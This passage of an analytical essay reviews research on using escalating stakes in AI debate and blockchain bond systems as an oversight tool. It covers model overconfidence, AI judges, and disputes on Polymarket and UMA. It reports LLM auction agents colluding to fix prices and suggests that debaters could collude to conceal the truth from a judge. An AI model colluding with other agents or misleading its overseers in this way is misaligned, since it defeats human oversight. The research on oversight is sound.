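There were four settings, each with 60 debates (120 debaters). In the first, two different models debated. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself and was told so in the prompt. In one of these three, the prompt also included the fact that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in another, the bets were public.

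| Setting | Average after opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Debates where both ended above 50% | Both above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 100% | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 95% | 35% |
| Copies, with even odds stated | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 61.7% | 0% |
| Copies, with public bets | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 93.3% | 33.3% |

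In all four settings, the debaters' average confidence that they would win rose by 7 to 11 percentage points during the debate. It should have been 50% throughout, however unequal the debaters were and whoever judged them, because only one side can win and an argument that helps one side hurts the other.

Confidence changed much more in some models than in others. In debates between different models, Gemma 3's confidence rose from 67.5% to 88.3%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 65.4% to 64.0%. Prasad and Nguyen found no link between overconfidence and either a model's size or whether it was a reasoning model.

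The instructions may explain part of the rise in confidence. Under the rebuttal template, each side writes down why it prevails right before the model rates its chances. The motions also have no correct answer, so the study doesn't show whether a debater would be as confident defending a false claim as a true one.

### Bets that nobody settled

The bets had no consequences for the models. A prompt in the paper's appendix includes a payout rule, under which each debater starts with 100 tokens and the winner receives both bets. But that prompt went to a separate model, which compared the bets with the private notes, and Prasad and Nguyen don't describe paying out any tokens. They also used judges only for the debates between different models, so the other three settings had no verdicts to settle the bets.

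The betting rule wouldn't have rewarded honest bets anyway. If the winner gets back its own bet plus the opponent's, a larger bet adds nothing to its winnings and increases its possible loss, so the best bet is zero. If the winner also gains an amount equal to its own bet, a model with a better than 50% chance of winning should bet everything. One model wrote that its copy would certainly bet high, so it should bet the maximum. Such reasoning doesn't seem to have distorted most bets, since the checking model found that 84% to 94% of them matched the private note, depending on the setting.

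Making the bets public changed little. According to the main text, the prompt in that setting only implied even odds, but the prompt in the appendix states them outright. If the appendix is right, the same statement that brought the opening average to exactly 50% with private bets had almost no effect with public ones.

The jury consisted of two copies each of three AI models, and its six members disagreed in 37 of the 60 debates. The side opposing the motion won 72% of the time, and Prasad and Nguyen couldn't explain why. They therefore don't use the verdicts to judge which debaters were right to be confident.

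### What overconfidence would do to a bond dispute

If models acted on the confidence they state, neither side would concede, and the judge would have to hear every case unless one side ran out of money. In debates between different models, debaters' average stated confidence after the opening speech was 6 points above the 67% chance of winning needed to justify a first challenge under doubling bonds. After the closing speech, it was 30 points above the 53% needed two bonds later.

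This would also be expensive for whoever posts the last bond. In a dispute that ends with a bond of 32, that party has staked 42 units against its opponent's 21. If it is 83% confident of winning, it expects to gain about 10 units, but if its real chance is 50%, it loses about 10 on average.

Under Christiano's wagers, the debaters' stakes would at least cover the hearing. When both sides put their chances at 83%, the judge keeps two thirds of the pot, so a 60-point hearing requires a pot of 90 points. At the opening average of 73%, it would require 131. More overconfident debaters can get a hearing with smaller stakes, so the judge's time runs out sooner.

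Stating the odds helped most, but this is possible only because the odds between two identical debaters are known, which they aren't in a real dispute. Prasad and Nguyen also asked each model to consider why its opponent might win. Average confidence then rose only from 67.0% to 70.1%, but 70.1% is still above every threshold in a dispute with doubling bonds. When the prompt falsely described the opponent as a highly skilled debater, confidence rose from 63.9% to 70.6%.

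People are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study in which US college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average. But the debaters' estimates had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, compared with 8 in the debates between different models, so at least one side should expect to lose and concede more often in debates between people.

### Bets on other models' answers

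Models may judge stakes better when they aren't defending a side. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, asked Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking to predict whether six other models would answer maths and logic questions correctly. In one condition, they only made predictions. In the other, they started with a million fictional coins and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. After every 25 questions, they learned the results and their new balance.

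The models staked more when they were more likely to be right:

| Coins staked | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Timing explains some of this pattern. Before the last round, the average balance had grown to 4.3 million coins, which allowed larger bets, and accuracy had also improved. But accuracy in the betting condition rose only from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last, so timing can't explain the whole difference between 74% and 99%.

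The coins had much less effect on overall accuracy. The models were right 81.5% of the time when betting and 79.1% when not, a difference that could be due to chance. Over the four rounds, their accuracy rose by 12 percentage points with betting and 3 without, although it started 4 points lower with betting. The task was fairly easy to learn because four of the six answering models were right at least 90% of the time and the other two at most 38%. Always predicting success for the first four and failure for the other two would have been right 86% of the time.

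A model's stake can therefore indicate its confidence, at least for simple questions. But Todasco's bettors had no opponent, couldn't raise a bet and had made no argument of their own.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models' forecasts of real events on 300 prediction-market questions and found every model overconfident. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model, and nearly 40 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better than giving every question the same 40% chance of a yes. More reasoning seemed to raise confidence without a matching gain in accuracy.

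By contrast, *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found that models were underconfident. Versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok forecast 104 football matches, and the teams they favoured won more often than the models predicted. This may be partly because favourites did better in this tournament than the betting odds implied.

The four agents mostly picked the same winners but staked different amounts. Their returns ranged from a loss of 18.1% for Claude to a gain of 10.3% for Grok. Betting a flat $100 on the market favourite in every match would have made $1,041, more than any of the four earned. So a model can make reasonable predictions and still choose its stakes badly. This matters in a bond dispute because the size and timing of the stakes determine whether a case reaches the judge.

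These results suggest that a model's calibration on forecasts is a poor guide to its confidence in a debate. They also suggest that it might help to let a fresh copy of the model, which hasn't argued for either side, decide whether to post the next bond. That copy would be less biased towards the debater's case, though it might still share the debater's mistakes.

### Persistence, concession and collusion

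A model's stated probability doesn't show what the model will do when staying in a debate carries a penalty. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) tested language models in a war of attrition. The models tended to end the game early, even without being trained to, but they held out longer in a version where the conditions changed over time.

The confidence study would suggest the opposite. One difference is that players in a war of attrition make no arguments, so they can't become more confident by reading their own. If debaters also conceded early when explicitly given the option, the judge would hear few cases, but an honest debater might give up as readily as a dishonest one.

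The role a prompt gives a model also affects its decisions. In August 2025 experiments, Barkett and colleagues asked OpenAI's o4-mini to advise a company whose earlier investment in a division had gone badly. When the company's finance chief proposed putting more money into that division, the model never agreed in 500 trials. When they then gave it the role of an executive who had championed a failing division for more than 20 years, it gave that division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget.

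The executive in that prompt also held stock options tied to the failing division, was going through a divorce and had to pay a child's college fees. So the prompt included reasons for the model's choice other than money already spent. Still, a debater instructed to defend an answer is in a milder version of the executive's position, unlike a judge or an outside adviser.

Barkett and colleagues found that pairs of equal copies nearly always kept backing a failing choice, but this result needs replication. Their statistical test uses about 68 as the number of such cases expected in each group if the type of pairing made no difference, while the totals they report imply about 180.

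There is less evidence on games that resemble the dollar auction. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 studies that compare language models with people in strategic games. The models were generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. The review found no published comparison for all-pay auctions, which include the dollar auction, so it doesn't show whether models overbid in them as people do.

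*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* reports that agents based on ChatGPT and DeepSeek systematically departed from equilibrium bidding in common-value auctions, where the item is worth the same to everyone but bidders have to estimate how much. A bond dispute has a similar structure, because both sides are estimating the same unknown verdict.

Agents that can communicate may also collude instead of competing. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes simulated auctions in which models coordinated for mutual gain. One of the participating models, o3, also read the records of every game, including its own, and scored each from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. The score was at least 7 in 75% of Grok 4's games, 51% of o3's, 36% of Claude Opus 4's and 23% of GPT-4o's. In a stake-escalating debate, debaters could collude in the same way by agreeing to concede after the first bond. The judge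 would then see a quick settlement at low stakes, whether or not the accepted answer was true.

### Training a prover and an estimator

Testing whether repeated losses would teach a model to estimate its chances better requires training the model, not just prompting it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models for prover-estimator debate, where the prover splits a claim into sub-claims and the estimator gives each one a probability.

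The experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate started with the claim that a particular answer was correct. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced the human judge and decided the last claim by majority vote over several checks.

Both debaters started from Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta with about a billion parameters, but trained separately. If the estimator gave a sub-claim the probability *p*, it received a penalty of

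(*y* − *p*)²

where *y* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An estimator that always says 50% is penalised 0.25 each time, and only real knowledge can bring the average below that. The prover earned rewards for finding claims that the estimator had misjudged and for divisions that led to the right answer. A further penalty kept it from moving too far from the original model.

Neither debater learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. In further runs with 3- and 8-billion-parameter models, the estimator's score still fluctuated heavily and the prover's reward stayed near zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator's guesses stayed close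 to 50% even though it could read the passage.

In their abstract, Guan and Hou write that the agents converged to degenerate strategies, either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or settling into equilibria that conveyed no information. Their detailed results support the weaker conclusion that the prover mostly failed to learn. It behaved almost as it did before training, so it can't have learned to exploit the estimator.

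This might have happened for several ordinary reasons. The main run lasted at most 100 iterations and updated the prover only every fifth one, so the prover received no more than 20 updates. The training signal was also noisy, because the judge's ruling on the last claim determined the labels for the claims above it. If those claims were unrelated, the labels may have been close to random.

Guan and Hou argue that the problem is structural, because incentives that work in equilibrium don't necessarily produce a signal that a model can learn from. That is plausible, but this experiment can't distinguish a structural problem from a lack of scale. The theorem assumes a prover that can answer nearly all its own sub-claims, which a billion-parameter model probably can't do for passages this long. Guan and Hou also list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among the likely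 causes. The run with the 8-billion-parameter model took four days and 200 GB of memory for 120 iterations.

The paper also doesn't report accuracy on new questions after training, so the experiment doesn't show whether this kind of debate gives better answers than asking the model directly. The experiment didn't test obfuscated arguments either, the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

Bonds would give the estimator a coarser training signal than the squared penalty, which differs between a 60% estimate and a 90% one. Under doubling bonds, a debater that needs at least a 57% chance of winning to justify posting 4 units would post them at either estimate, and would gain or lose the same amount. Training on bond disputes alone might therefore teach a model when to concede but not how to state its confidence accurately.

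### The missing comparison

None of these experiments let two models raise binding stakes against each other before a judge. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters faced an opponent but won or lost nothing on their bets. Todasco's models won and lost coins but had no one to outbid. Guan and Hou used debaters' rewards in training, but neither debater could raise the stakes or concede.

A direct test would run the same debates with no stakes, with fixed stakes and with rising stakes. The questions would need known answers that the judge can't easily find, as with questions about a passage that only the debaters can read. One debater would defend the right answer and the other a wrong one. With no stakes, the judge would rule on every debate. With fixed stakes, each side would put up 10 points or concede. With rising stakes, the required stake would double until one side conceded or asked the judge to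 rule. Points would have to carry over from one debate to the next, because otherwise losing them would have no consequence for the model.

The researchers would need to record how often the right answer wins, how many debates the judge hears and which side concedes. If rising stakes sent 30% of debates to the judge, a fair control would be a judge who hears a random 30% and decides the rest by tossing a coin. If the judge is right 80% of the time, this control would get 59% of debates right. Assuming the judge is equally accurate in both setups, debate with rising stakes would beat the control if more than half of the concessions came from the dishonest side, and would match a judge who hears every debate if 80% did.

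About 900 debates per version would be enough to detect an increase in accuracy from 80% to 85% at the usual statistical standards. With AI judges and short debates, this could be cheap, since Prasad and Nguyen spent about $13 generating all their debates. Human judges would cost far more, but they are needed to learn how models behave towards the people they are supposed to convince.

The same debates could then test the effect of an outside gain by giving the dishonest side an extra 100 points whenever its answer stands. If the theory is right, that side should hold out longer and concede only when the bonds are larger. Repeating the test after training the debaters on the results would show whether they learn to concede when they are wrong or just concede more often, right or wrong.

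## What deployed bond systems show

People have used blockchains for years to stake money on disputed answers, with final judges of very different quality. In some systems, the judge is a program that reruns one step of a computation. In others, token holders vote on a public fact, such as whether two countries have reached a deal. In some newer designs, AI models decide.

### Computations

The OP Stack is software for running rollups. A challenger who thinks a rollup has reported a wrong result to the main blockchain can start a dispute game. The two sides narrow down where in the computation they disagree, as Alice and Bob did when they counted primes, until one step is left. A program on the main blockchain then carries out that step to settle who was right. The game has up to 73 levels, and 73 halvings can find one step among about 9 × 10^21.

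Every claim in the game needs a bond. As Taiwo (2024), in *Incentivizing honesty and participation in the OP Stack's Fault Proof System*, explains, the bond should at least pay an honest player for the cost of answering the claim. It should also be small enough for many people to afford. The documentation of Base, a rollup built on the OP Stack, sets the bond at level *d* to

400,000 × 1.09493^*d* units of gas

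Gas measures computing work on Ethereum, and the formula assumes a fixed price of 200 billionths of an ether per unit. The bond is therefore 0.08 ether at the top, passes 1 ether at level 28 and reaches 60 ether at level 73. At the top and at level 73, the bond is about twice the cost of the reply it has to cover.

These bonds grow by 9.5% per level instead of doubling. Doubling over 73 levels would require far more ether than exists. Doubling is also unnecessary, because anyone who has run the computation knows what result the program will give. An honest player's chance of winning is close to 100%, which is enough to justify posting any of these bonds.

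Taiwo worries more about liars who outspend honest players. A reply at the deepest level can cost far more than one at the level above, so the bonds rise on a smooth scale instead of following these costs exactly. Otherwise, an attacker could make cheap false claims at level 72, and honest players would have to post an expensive bond to answer each one.

A player whose claim holds gets the bond back, and the bond on a false claim goes to whoever countered it. If several people countered it, the one who placed the disagreement at the earliest point in the computation gets the bond. Base needs this rule because some false claims about later parts of the computation are impossible to counter, and a liar could otherwise use them to collect bonds.

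If a dispute over a false result runs through every level with one claim at each, the proposer posts about 330 ether in total and the challenger about 361. The challenger gets the 361 back and wins the proposer's 330. Few individuals have that much ether to lock up, and Taiwo concedes that the design doesn't use capital efficiently.

People can also overrule the program. On Base, a guardian can blacklist a dispute, and bonds stay locked for seven days so that the system's owner can take them back if a bug has sent them to the wrong side. The contract can also refund everyone. These safeguards make sense for new code, but users have to trust the guardian and the owner as well as the mathematics. Taiwo and Base describe how the incentives should work but give no count of real disputes, so their accounts don't show whether challengers turn up when they should.

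It may be possible to verify prices without a judge. *Proposal for a trust-minimized price oracle*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, proposes that anyone who reports a price must offer to trade at it. Suppose a liar reports that ether costs $1,500 when it really costs $3,000, and backs this with 0.1 ether and $150. Anyone can then buy the 0.1 ether, worth $300, for $150, so the liar loses $150. The buyer must state a new price and back it with 1.5 times as much ether. If the liar disputes that price and repeats the false one, they must back it with 0.225 ether and lose another $337.50.

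A false price is a bad trade, so the loss doesn't depend on anyone's verdict. But people can't buy and sell most claims, including most AI answers. According to the post, the design also can't put a firm limit on losses in yes-or-no bets. An attacker who can keep other people's transactions off the blockchain until the time limit passes could make a false price stand.

### Public facts

On Reality.eth, the two sides of a dispute keep doubling the bond, and an arbitrator decides if neither gives way. George's *The Kleros-Realitio Oracle Explainer* (Realitio is an earlier name for Reality.eth) describes a version in which the arbitrator is a Kleros jury of 500, with no further appeal. Kleros skips its smaller juries because the rounds of bonds have already served as appeals. Whoever calls the jury pays a fee that is never refunded, but receives the bond on the false answer if they win. If each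 juror costs as much as the first bond, the bond has to double nine times, to 512 times its original size, before it covers the fee. In small disputes, such a jury can deter lies only through the threat that the bonds will eventually grow that large.

Polymarket has left a much larger record of disputes. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, and the answer stands if nobody disputes it within a set period. On most of Polymarket's question contracts, the first dispute usually reopens the question for a new proposal. If someone disputes that proposal too, the question can go to a vote of UMA's token holders.

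*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructs these events from the blockchain through November 2025. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts them up to the start of September 2026. An older figure, from UMA itself, covers everyone who used its oracle.

| Count | Proposed answers | Disputes | Share disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMA's early figure | over 22,000 | – | 1.67% |
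| Nechepurenko, to November 2025 | 159,447 | 1,604 | 1.01% |
| Jia and colleagues, to August 2026 | 2,123,464 | 4,334 | 0.20% |
| Difference between the last two | 1,964,017 | 2,730 | 0.14% |

If the two later counts are comparable, people disputed new answers about one-seventh as often after November 2025 as before. One possible reason is that Polymarket had begun using a version of UMA's oracle that can restrict who proposes answers. In Nechepurenko's data, people disputed 0.26% of the answers proposed through that version, compared with 2.6% on one of the older contracts, but the two handled different questions at different times. Other possible reasons are that the mix of questions changed or that the same number of challengers are trying to watch far more answers.

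Few disputes lasted long. Polymarket's contracts reopened questions 1,477 times, and people disputed the new proposal in 253 of these cases, or 17%. That is about 20 times the rate for first proposals, as expected if mostly hard questions are reopened. Only 75 questions reopened more than once, and one reopened four times. After a second dispute, a question typically took another three to four days to settle.

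Nechepurenko also reports that 99.8% to 99.9% of first answers on the newer version matched the settled answer in each month from September to November 2025. These rates don't show how accurate the first answers were, because an answer that nobody disputes automatically becomes the settled answer. About 86 first answers didn't match, and there were 144 disputes on that version, so roughly 60% of disputes seem to have changed the answer. This is only an estimate, because Nechepurenko couldn't observe the votes and had to leave some cases out of the comparison.

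Many of the changed answers may have been premature rather than false. According to UMA, more than 80% of disputes are about timing, for example because someone proposed an answer before the event was over. UMA concludes that people challenge only about 0.4% of answers on their accuracy, and then says that its voters agree on 99.6% of the questions that reach a vote. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because the 99.6% appears to be the share of all answers that nobody challenged on accuracy, and almost none of those reached a vote.

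### Why few disputes prove little

Suppose challengers dispute only false answers. If they catch every one, then 0.2% of the two million answers on Polymarket were false. If they catch only one in six, as in the earlier inspection game example, then 1.2% were false and about 21,700 false answers went undisputed. The number of disputes is the same in both cases.

When Polymarket traders have money on both sides of a question, some of them lose if a false answer stands, so they have a reason to check it even if the bond alone wouldn't pay for their time. A gain from outside the bond can therefore bring in an honest challenger, though it can also make a liar hold out. In a market with little trading, this motive to check is weak. About 26% of the markets in Jia and colleagues' catalogue show no trades, though some trades may be missing from the records. Most uses of AI lack the advantage of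 having traders on both sides. An AI-written research report may have no reader who loses money if it is wrong, so the lack of a challenge is even weaker evidence that the report is right.

An operator could estimate how many false answers stand by carefully checking a random sample of the undisputed ones. If 300 checks found no errors, the operator could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of undisputed answers were false. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks with no errors found. The operator would first have to define what counts as an error, which is what Polymarket's most expensive disputes have been about.

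### Contested votes

In March 2025, UMA's voters settled a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* calls the result questionable and reports that one participant cast 25% of the votes. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, cites this market as an example of how smaller token holders may be afraid to vote for the truth when large holders visibly back a wrong answer.

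UMA fines voters who end up in the minority, which rewards them for predicting the majority rather than for being right. The majority is usually right when the truth is obvious. But *SoK* found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and that 13 controlled more than 65%, which was enough to pass a result. If these holders expect one another to back the same answer, none of them has to fear the fine. *SoK* also warns that successful attacks could lower the token's price, which would make the next attack cheaper.

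Another market, which drew more than $200 million in trading, was on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* recounts that some traders called this a suit, while others pointed out that it had no tie and that the pieces didn't match. People proposed and disputed both answers, and the vote went to "No". Traders complained that a few large holders had decided the vote, but UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied any manipulation.

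In 2026, the company Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but didn't disclose the sale until 1 June. A Polymarket contract on whether Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May drew more than $60 million in trading. Two people proposed "No", and challengers disputed both proposals. Polymarket then added a note that confirmation after the deadline didn't count. Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* argues that the question was about when the sale took place, not when Strategy announced it. While the vote on the dispute was still running, the price of "Yes" fell below 1 cent, so traders expected the voters to side with Polymarket's note.

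An even larger market, on a peace deal with Iran, was in dispute in mid-June. Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that the contract required a "permanent" peace, while the two sides had reached only an interim agreement. Trading volume overstates what traders could gain from a false ruling, because the same shares can change hands many times. Even so, a bond in such a dispute is likely to be small compared with what large traders can win or lose.

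In the Strategy case, nobody disputed that the company had sold bitcoin before the deadline. The two sides disagreed about what the question meant, and larger bonds can't settle a disagreement about meaning. Someone who reads the question literally and gets the facts right can still lose their bond if the voters read it differently.

The rules can also point to a false answer. Protos describes a market on whether the US Department of Government Efficiency would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts before March. The rules named a website as the source. The site showed more than $3 billion in cuts, but its figures came from false claims by the department, so voters had to choose between following the rules and giving the true answer.

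Polymarket often tries to prevent such disputes by clarifying the rules. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by question creators across 1,350 questions. Most came after the question had opened but before anyone had proposed an answer. Clarifications can remove ambiguity, but they also let the operator influence the verdict without voting.

### Judges who bet on the outcome

UMA's voters are allowed to bet on the questions they decide. A Wall Street Journal analysis, republished by Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, linked at least 60% of voters active over the past year to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, or nearly one in five, at least one voter had bet on the result. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes.

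The fact that some voters had bet on the results doesn't show that their bets changed any verdicts. In one 2026 dispute, voters had to decide whether a truce between Israel and the Lebanese government counted as a ceasefire with Hezbollah. Voters with 87% of the tokens said it did. A bettor with few tokens couldn't have produced that majority, though a few bettors with many tokens could have supplied much of it.

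A voter who calls himself Scout defended the practice, saying that voters without a bet spend at most five minutes on a dispute, while those with one have a reason to look for the right answer. He sat on the committee of UMA.rocks, a group that votes on behalf of other holders and cast 8% of the votes in recent disputes. UMA.rocks dismissed him in April 2026 over allegations of earlier market manipulation, which he denied.

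Scout reasonably argues that voters who gain little from a correct verdict have little reason to study a difficult case. Challengers likewise have little reason to check an answer that is probably right. But a voter who has bet on an answer has a reason to look for arguments for that answer, whether or not it is true. UMA's fine doesn't correct this, because a bettor who expects to be in the majority doesn't expect to pay it.

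Both companies reject the criticism. A Polymarket spokeswoman said that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote and that the system avoids giving authority to any single decision maker. Nechepurenko's counts imply a similar figure. But disputed markets had drawn about $972 million in trading by late October 2025, according to *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, did call the process "messy" in March 2026 and promised improvements.

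James Fry, a spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA, said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. Mint also reports that Polymarket has overruled UMA on rare occasions, so the company, like the guardian on Base, can act as a judge above the official one. A newer version of the system, audited by the security firm OpenZeppelin, has an approved party settle undisputed questions but still sends disputed ones to UMA's voters.

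### AI models as judges

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* tested whether language models with web access would reach the same verdicts as UMA's voters. DeepSeek V3.1's verdicts matched the voters' in 232 of 259 disputed markets (89.6%). A search version of GPT-4o had the lowest rate of the five models, at 71.4%. Where the verdicts differed, either the model or the voters could have been wrong. The models were instructed to use only information from before the vote, but their searches could still have turned up the result because the votes had already taken place.

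The best model was right only 57% of the time when predicting disputes from a market's rules, where guessing would give 50%. This makes sense if ambiguity often becomes visible only after the event. When the suit market opened, nobody knew that Zelenskyy would wear an outfit that people could reasonably say was or wasn't a suit.

GenLayer is designing its blockchain around such judgements. Its contracts can include questions in ordinary language and use information from the web. One validator, a computer that runs an AI model, proposes a result. Other validators work out their own results and vote in secret, and the majority decides. According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, someone who disagrees posts a bond, and new validators join the original group and decide whether to reopen the case. If they reopen it, one of the new validators proposes a result and the combined group votes on it.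 The number of validators doubles with each further appeal until there is a majority or every validator has taken part. Appellants earn a reward if they succeed and may lose the bond if they fail.

As in Kleros, the bond pays for a larger panel. GenLayer justifies this with Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority of independent voters is more likely to be right than any one of them if each is right more than half the time. If each validator is right 82% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 91% of the time on a panel of three, about 98% on a panel of seven and about 99.8% on a panel of 15. GenLayer's descriptions of the process include no measured accuracy to compare with these figures.

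### How much a panel of models adds

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) provides such measurements for a panel of three models that answered 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market that settles its own disputes. The panel consisted of DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model, which Kota calls GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables. None of them is a leading model today. All three received the same search results for each question.

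A majority vote was right on 82.93% of the questions, barely better than the best single model at 82.42%. Weighting the votes by confidence raised this to 83.43%, but that gain could be due to chance. The majority would have been right about 91% of the time if the models' mistakes had been independent, but Llama was wrong on 77% of the questions that DeepSeek got wrong.

Some of this overlap came from the shared search results. All three models answered that the actor Glen Powell had not hosted an episode in the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*, because none of the ten articles they received mentioned it. Validators that search separately might share fewer mistakes. But the models also misread good evidence in the same way. On a question about cuts to Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, all three found figures that implied a "Yes" but answered "No" because no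 article explicitly said that the bill had become law.

Disagreement between the models was a good sign that a person should look at the question. When all three agreed, they were right 88.34% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 57.82% of the time. The models' confidence added useful information when they agreed but almost none when they didn't. If people always ruled correctly, referring questions to them would have these effects:

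| Questions that go to people | Share referred | Accuracy on the rest | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 82.93% | 82.9% |
| Those on which the models split | 17.7% | 88.34% | 90.4% |
| Those on which they split or had low average confidence | 52.6% | 97.87% | 99.0% |

The last rule catches most errors but leaves people with more than half of the work. Kota tested these rules on the same questions used to devise them, so the rules might do less well on new questions. The answers treated as correct were Kalshi's own rulings, which can also be wrong.

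An AI judge's overall accuracy also depends heavily on the subjects it is asked about. The confidence-weighted panel was right on 92.9% of sports questions but only 58% of questions about companies. Kota cites a similar pattern in a single-model system from Chainlink Labs, which was right on 99.7% of sports questions and 84.3% of political ones.

Checking whether models agree is a cheaper way than bonds to decide which cases need a person, since nobody has to put up money. But it misses the 114 questions, almost one in ten, on which all three models were wrong together. A bond would let someone who knew the right answer object, but the appeal can correct a shared mistake only if it brings in different models, better evidence or a person.

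### Did discussion make the panel worse?

Kota also let the models read one another's reasoning and change their answers. Accuracy was 76.11%, lower than that of any single model working alone. Kota attributes this to "persuasive errors", where models abandoned correct answers after reading confident but wrong reasoning. That would be a serious problem for debate, because a dishonest debater would mislead a judge in the same way.

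The detailed counts don't support this explanation. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers after reading one another's reasoning. Of these changes, 45 replaced a right answer with a wrong one and 43 did the opposite, for a net loss of two right answers. DeepSeek gained six right answers from its changes, yet its final accuracy was almost 6 percentage points lower than when it worked alone.

Most of the gap must therefore have existed before the discussion began. When the models agreed in the first round, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% in the version without discussion. The first round should have been the same in both versions, so something else must have differed, possibly the OpenAI model. The experiment shows that discussion helped very little, but it doesn't show that discussion did much harm.

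### Correct runs and correct answers

A dispute system like the OP Stack's can also check whether an AI model ran as its operator claims. The proposals *opML*, *TAO* and *EigenAI* aim to do this in some form. If a challenger gets a different output from the same model and input, the two sides can, in principle, narrow the disagreement to one small calculation and have a program repeat it. This would catch an operator who secretly used a cheaper model or changed the output.

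Wrong answers would still pass. If the three models in Kota's experiment ran properly, all 203 of the majority's mistakes would pass. In the Glen Powell case, a program could repeat the calculation that led to "No", but it couldn't detect that the search results were missing an article.

If the operator loses its bond only when the run was faulty, the bond deters tampering but not wrong answers. An operator who knows that a model is unreliable on some subject can keep selling its answers on that subject without risking the bond. If the bond also covers wrong answers, someone has to decide whether an answer is right, and a program can no longer make the final decision.
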